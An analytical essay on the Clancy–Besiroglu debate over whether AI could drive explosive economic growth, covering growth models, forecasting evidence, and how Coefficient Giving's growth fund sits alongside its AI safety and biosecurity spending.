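If machines take over 75% of the tasks in an economy where people once did everything, the formula implies that output rises 1.8-fold with Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3. Moving all the workers to the remaining quarter of the tasks multiplies output by another four, for a total gain of about sevenfold. With a σ of 0.5, the total is sixteenfold. Besiroglu's tenfold gain is therefore plausible even on assumptions that skeptics use, provided that machines are almost free and everyone can retrain. A hundredfold gain would require tasks to substitute for each other more easily.

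A sevenfold rise over ten years is growth of 22% a year, which is explosive. Over 30 years it is 7% a year, and over a century it is 2%, the economy's usual rate. So the disagreement is largely about how quickly automation would happen. Besiroglu said Clancy would have to show that it would take about a century. Besiroglu himself expected at most a few decades between having enough computing power to automate the first 20% of tasks and having enough for 90%.

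Clancy replied that companies had always been free to build as many machines as they liked, and that rising wages had given them more and more reason to automate the remaining work, yet growth had stayed the same. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines took over one small step at a time, and that engineers had to design each one and reorganize the work around it. AI that could do anything a person can do might take over many tasks at once, and developers could improve it partly by adding computing power. He said the computation used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade, a 100-million-fold increase. Doubling at that pace gives only about a millionfold increase. Clancy accepted the larger figure and remarked that growth had not picked up.

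The historical record cannot resolve this disagreement, because both accounts predict steady growth as long as people remain essential to many tasks. The record shows that slow automation leaves growth unchanged, but it does not show that AI will automate work slowly.

### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy expected automation to be slow because "a billion little bottlenecks" would get in its way. Much work is physical and needs robots that may be hard to build. Many jobs leave no written record for AI to learn from, so a robot might have to learn them as slowly as a human apprentice does. Even a clever researcher has to wait for crops to grow and diseases to progress. People still pay to see live performers, and they may insist on human judges. Builders need planning permission, drug companies need clinical trials, and doctors and lawyers need licenses. In politics, advertising and patent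 disputes, the benefits of better AI on each side may cancel out. Clancy's fund now pays people to lower some of these barriers, including limits on housing and slow clinical trials.

Besiroglu took regulation seriously but doubted that it would hold. He said the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year, so a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 ten years later. Governments would need surveillance on a vast scale to stop people from building such systems. The possible gains would also give companies and countries a powerful motive to remove or evade the rules. The argument about falling costs is a better answer to rules against building AI than to rules about using it, since a hospital could still need permission to replace its doctors even if training became cheaper. He admitted that regulation had probably held back nuclear energy, and that it was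 hard to be confident either way.

He suggested reducing research delays by running more experiments at the same time. Engineers could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs almost simultaneously, instead of launching one, watching it explode and trying again the next year. AI could also plan more informative experiments and replace some of them with simulations. As for raw materials, he wanted skeptics to show that a material was vital, that it would have no substitute even with advanced technology, and that nobody could increase its supply tenfold.

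Clancy said that several bottlenecks together could prevent explosive growth even if no single one did, because different ones would slow different industries. Industries with no bottlenecks might improve very quickly, but their products would become cheap and make up a shrinking share of the economy. Software, for example, is about 2% of US GDP. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula with a σ of 0.5, unlimited productivity at everything software does now would raise GDP by only about 2%.

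Clancy also noticed that some of Besiroglu's answers assumed what they were meant to prove. Governments might drop their rules to get enormous gains, but they have less reason to do so if other bottlenecks keep the gains small. A weakness of Clancy's own argument is that he never estimated how much any of the bottlenecks would slow growth. Without such estimates, a long list of obstacles is compatible with growth of either 3% or 15% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same complaint about many arguments against explosive growth.

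He ended by saying that he distrusts economic models outside the conditions they were built to explain. Economists leave out details that seem unimportant, and some of those details might matter a great deal in a world full of advanced AI. He was willing to conclude from the models that growth would rise, but not by how much. The same doubt applies to using models to rule out explosive growth, so his low odds rest mostly on a century of steady growth. Besiroglu started from a longer history, in which growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution.

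In closing, Besiroglu said that any probability of explosive growth from 25% to 75% balanced the conflicting evidence. Clancy's estimate fell just outside that range. Clancy proposed that they meet again once GDP per person had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

### Why the arguments persuade so few people

*Asterisk* returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* The writer is evidently Clancy, since he calls himself a skeptic and says he took part in the 2023 dialogue. When the debate came out, Clancy told his newsletter readers in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that "I'm the skeptic and Tamay the advocate".

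He uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the pandemic forecasts in his report on science, to show how little argument does to settle disagreements. Participants estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. The median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. After months of discussion, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% while the experts' was still 25%, which widened the gap from fivefold to tenfold. These figures are not directly comparable with the odds in the 2023 debate, because tournament participants did not have to assume that advanced AI would exist.

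The organizers then brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. Over two months, each spent 20 to 80 hours on the arguments and had to summarize the other side's position to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

The essay's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people are right not to change their minds much. Their beliefs depend mainly on their prior expectations, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI. Suppose a new finding is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the finding should move someone who puts the chance of explosive growth at 15% to 26%, and someone at 65% to 79%. They would still be more than 50 points apart. To move from 15% to 65%, a person would need evidence about ten times as likely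 in the first case as in the second.

This account is fairer to both sides than the usual complaint that economists don't understand AI or that technologists don't understand economics. But even a strong argument can fail to persuade people. Clancy admits his explanation is close to a tautology and turns to the economic models for support.

### The models and the evidence in 2026

His main example is work by Jones and Tonetti that uses 70 years of US data to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. They found that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, productivity in private business would have grown 87% less since then. Most of the gain came from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster. In the computer industry, the difference is 9.5 points.

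In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without any acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite incomes are a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy, which was Clancy's worry in 2023.

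The results depend heavily on both the rate of automation and the elasticity, σ. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the advantage of machines in private business falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. Unlimited automation of all mental work, which they take to be a third of the economy, raises output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, but more than triples it if σ is 0.75. A model described in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* sets σ at one, which rules out bottlenecks, and growth becomes explosive when AI has automated only 13% of tasks.

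AI has meanwhile improved very quickly without yet raising measured productivity much. Peter McCrory, chief economist of the AI company Anthropic, said at Harvard in September 2026 that the range of tasks AI models can complete on their own doubles about every four to seven months, as Zhao Ying (2026) reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. He said productivity gains lag because companies have to reorganize their data and work before they benefit. The economist Daron Acemoglu sees little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, according to Fortune (2026), and notes that employment in customer service has barely changed.

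So far, the evidence favors Besiroglu on how fast AI would improve and Clancy on how slowly it would change the economy. Neither result is decisive, because the debate was about AI that can do nearly everything, which companies do not yet have. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that will one day automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one in which 3% of tasks always need people, so steady growth would be poor evidence that bottlenecks are permanent. Their faster simulation is easier to test because growth exceeds 4% from the start, while official forecasts for the United States, as Zhao gives them, are between 1.7% and 2.4%.

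Even companies that build AI mostly expect less than explosive growth. McCrory estimated that current models, used as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. That gain would be large but would leave growth nearer 4% than 20%. Anthropic has also published scenarios with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). The company calls the last "extreme", and it is still below the threshold in the 2023 debate.

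Besiroglu has not changed his mind, and he now has a financial stake in the outcome. He and Ege Erdil, his co-author on the 2023 paper, founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI to do jobs. In its launch statement, which Zvi quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, the company said that completely automating labor would probably bring explosive growth. Its investors include Patrick Collison, who also contributed to Clancy's fund.

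Besiroglu made his case again in an October 2025 talk at Stanford, reported in Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*. He said that a data-center chip costing about $50,000 performs roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain. If software used that computing power as efficiently as a brain does, he argued, the chip could earn back its price within a year, and the economy's productive capacity could double annually. He suggested that economists might change their minds if AI could do complex office work cheaply in a full simulation. That would be strong evidence of what AI can do, but much weaker evidence about Clancy's bottlenecks, most of which a simulated office leaves out.

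## How the growth program fits with the funder's views on AI

Open Philanthropy looked into explosive growth two years before Clancy debated it with Besiroglu. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder, examined whether the world economy might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. The funder wanted an answer because it had to decide how to divide its spending between AI risk and its other causes.

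His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated in a draft report that transformative AI was about 50% likely by 2050 and 80% likely by 2100. She defined this as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. If economists had strong grounds for expecting growth of about 3% a year until 2100, Cotra's estimates would have to be too high. Davidson checked whether they had such grounds and concluded that they did not.

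### Davidson's estimate and Clancy's

The historical record supports two different forecasts. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. But the world economy's growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and only a few hundred more to reach 3%. Another colleague, David Roodman, fitted a curve to the longer record, and the curve reaches infinity by 2047. In a survey Davidson cites, all the experts thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Davidson gave the survey limited weight because its organizers had shown the experts only twentieth-century growth rates and had not mentioned AI.

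Like Besiroglu, Davidson thought that growth sped up because more people had more ideas, which in turn fed more people. The economist Michael Kremer had compared five regions that developed in isolation. His ranking of them by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched his ranking by technology in 1500, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Davidson argued that AI could restart the process unless some essential step in finding or applying ideas still needed people, a reservation Clancy shares.

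In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a summary for general readers, Davidson put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He combined a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time with a more than one-third chance that explosive growth then follows. He also saw at least a 25% chance of a slowdown, with the world economy growing about 1.4% a year by 2100, a rate at which it doubles about every 50 years.

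Clancy's 10% to 20% is best compared with Davidson's one third, since both assume that very capable AI exists. Davidson set a higher threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year against roughly 20% in the 2023 debate, so the two men disagree by more than the difference between their percentages. The comparison is rough because, in the debate, the growth also had to last a decade. Replacing Davidson's odds with Clancy's would lower the chance of explosive growth this century from 10% to between 3% and 6%.

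A funder can run both an AI safety program and a growth program even if its staff disagree about whether AI will soon transform the economy. Even a 5% chance that this will happen within a few years is a strong reason to fund AI safety, but a weak reason to stop funding work on ordinary growth. If explosive growth would make a grant worthless, a 10% chance of it reduces the grant's expected value by only 10%.

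### What the funder says and spends

Davidson and Cotra both left in 2025, and by then the funder's leaders had become more convinced that AI would advance quickly. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, had worked mostly on global health and wellbeing and was at first skeptical that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had made better predictions than he had. He now saw continued fast progress as the default, although he noted that such extrapolation can also feed financial bubbles. He described the funder's AI grants as "a diversified approach" of work that seems useful across many possible futures.

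The funder's AI program is called Navigating Transformative AI. Its web page, which Longterm Wiki copied in March 2026, says that AI could benefit people enormously but also poses serious risks from "misuse, accidents, loss of control, and other problems". The program had made more than 480 grants by then.

By September the funder had become more urgent. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of those two areas wrote that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The funder also began *Project Tailwind*, a search for people to found AI safety organizations, saying that the world "is not ready for transformative AI".

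Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, although Berger warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically. The growth fund spends about $40 million a year, less than 4% of that 2026 figure. A grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, is larger than the growth fund's three-year budget. Epoch AI, where Besiroglu worked at the time of the debate, is getting $68 million over three years, partly for new programs on the economics of AI.

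In his letter, Berger was nevertheless glad that Coefficient Giving was "(finally) doing more to accelerate economic growth", through Clancy's fund and a newer Global Growth Fund under Justin Sandefur.

The funder does not routinely rank growth grants against AI grants. Clancy's fund is part of its global health and wellbeing work, while AI falls under its work on global catastrophic risks. Berger says the funder tries to equalize the good done by the last dollar spent within each cause, but only "sometimes" does this across causes.

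### Growth grants and AI risk

The Innovation Policy program was meant to pursue its aim without unduly increasing risks. Berger and Reid did not repeat this condition when they announced the larger fund that absorbed the program, the Abundance and Growth Fund, and it is not in the fund's list of 28 thoughts either. The closest remark in the list is that when a technology has unintended effects, it is better to find a replacement without them than to give up the technology. This is reasonable advice for a problem like engine pollution, but it does not help with an irreversible disaster.

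The funder pays for the safety work that Clancy recommends in his report. It gave $30 million for biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. This is much more than it puts into the growth fund, which some people may worry will bring forward the biological dangers the report describes.

Clancy left AI out of the report because its advances come mostly from companies, and that reason still holds for most science grants. Helping the NIH choose proposals better does not help a company train a larger model. The reason is weaker for some of the fund's other work. The fund now supports faster energy construction, and data centers need a great deal of electricity. It is also interested in skilled migration, which brings engineers to AI companies as well as scientists to universities.

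AI systems now do scientific research, which creates a different problem for Clancy's argument. His reason covers only the effect of academic science on AI, leaving out the reverse effect. If AI companies increasingly drive progress in biology, a year of academic science contributes less to both the cures and the dangers, and his estimates overstate how much a funder can change either. Metascience would then be both less risky and less valuable than he calculated.

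His model is also sensitive to when AI arrives, because AI accounts for most of the 2% chance each year that past trends stop holding. If that yearly chance were 5%, the odds of such a break within 14 years would still be only about even. But the chance that past trends still hold when the benefits of science reach the average person, 74 years from now, would fall from 22% to about 2%. The chance that they still hold when the biological dangers begin, after 15 years, would fall only from 74% to 46%.

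On these assumptions, the estimated benefits fall by nine tenths and the dangers by little more than a third. Someone who shares the AI team's expectations and uses Clancy's model unchanged should therefore value grants to speed up science much less. Housing grants lose less value, because people can move into new homes within a few years. The calculation is unfavorable to science because it gives no value to anything after transformative AI arrives, when good scientific institutions might be worth more.

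### Slow approvals in a faster economy

Clancy's team makes this kind of argument about approval processes in the 28 thoughts. They argue that faster invention would make it more valuable to remove delays in using new technologies, such as slow approvals and permits.

Suppose ten good drugs enter clinical trials each year, and each will save 1,000 lives a year once doctors can prescribe it. A reform that shortens trials by one year saves 10,000 lives for each year's drugs. If AI raises the number of drugs to 100, the same reform saves 100,000. The real gain would be smaller, because the extra drugs might not be as good and hospitals would struggle to find ten times as many patients for trials. But the reasoning holds, so the fund has a reason to exist even if AI does most of the inventing.

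Trials also keep harmful drugs away from patients, so having many more new drugs makes careful screening more valuable too. The fund's staff accept a version of this point, writing that fast change creates losers as well as winners and makes it more important to get approval rules right. They want approval systems that get better results in less time, which is harder than having fewer rules.

This work is in tension with Clancy's forecast, because he expects slow approvals to be among the bottlenecks that hold growth down. Berger and Reid said the fund might also try to limit occupational licensing, another bottleneck on his list. If the fund's grantees succeeded completely, Clancy would have to raise his estimate of the odds of explosive growth.

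Clancy can expect bad rules to last and still pay to change them without contradicting himself. His forecast also depends on many obstacles together, and the fund has no program to address some of them, such as the time crops take to grow or audiences' preference for live performers. Faster permits in a few American cities would leave most of these obstacles in place. But this defense limits what he can promise. If the remaining obstacles would hold back an economy full of AI, they may also reduce the gains from removing any one of them.

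A funder that thinks the world is unprepared for AI might also want to keep some of the delays, since they give people time to adjust. I don't expect this to matter much for trials and housing.

A hospital's licensing rules may keep AI from replacing its doctors, but they do not stop a company from training a more powerful model. The funder fears that people could misuse such a model or lose control of it, and either could happen before any hospital uses it to treat patients.

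Energy is the exception, because faster approval of power plants and transmission lines could make it easier to run more AI. In the 28 thoughts, the staff argue that energy projects should be built faster because modern technology emits less carbon, which helps other countries too. They do not mention data centers.

### One policy director for both

In July 2026 the funder put Caleb Watney in charge of both its US AI policy work and the growth fund. His new post also covers government relations, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress and, as co-chief executive, managed its work on metascience, skilled immigration and AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who previously ran the US AI policy grants, helped recruit him and now focuses on AI governance and international policy.

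Clancy, who had worked with Watney at the institute, said that very few people had such "extensive national policymaking expertise bridging frontier AI and the work we do". Watney argues for combining the subjects because almost every policy goal, from AI to housing, depends on wiser and more capable institutions. His argument is most convincing for state capacity, since a government that can hire experts quickly will be better at judging both a new drug and a new AI model.

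The appointment is less helpful when the goals conflict, as they might over electricity for data centers. It does at least make one person responsible for noticing such conflicts. But Watney and Clancy both came from an institute that the funder helped to found, so they may be slow to question assumptions they share.

### Critics of the combination

Some of the funder's usual supporters were unhappy when it announced the growth fund in March 2025. One objected that it was unclear whether faster science was good for the world at this point, and wanted the funder to pay instead for differential technological development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. In his report, Clancy answers part of this objection for biology, but he gives no similar estimate for AI.

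The objection is weaker if it is about money. Closing the growth fund would add less than 4% to the AI budget, and half of the fund's $120 million comes from donors other than Good Ventures, and those donors gave it for growth. The head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking says a shortage of staff time is the main constraint on that work. Critics would do better to ask the fund to restore the old condition about risk and explain how it applies to energy and migration.

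James Pethokoukis, who writes about economics at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has the opposite complaint. In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (2026), he accuses an "AI safety establishment" of deciding who may develop the technology. The following month, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), he extended the complaint to the abundance movement, which Clancy's fund helps to finance. He attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to a dislike of risk and disruption. That may be true of some people, but Berger says he takes AI more seriously because its abilities kept growing faster than he expected.

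Critics on the left think the abundance movement is too friendly to AI companies. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* cites a former lobbyist for OpenAI and Oracle who started a centrist political group and aligned it with the movement. In a passage quoted by the Revolving Door Project, the journalist Jerusalem Demsas, whose magazine was among those criticized, replied that developers have little trouble building data centers and do not need a movement like the one for housing. If she is right, the fund's energy work will speed up AI less than critics might fear.

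The lobbyist's career is not evidence about Clancy's fund. But Coefficient Giving has its own connection to the AI industry's fortunes, because Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy and wants the funder to work with more donors. Some of the money for AI safety and faster growth may therefore come from people who got rich building AI.
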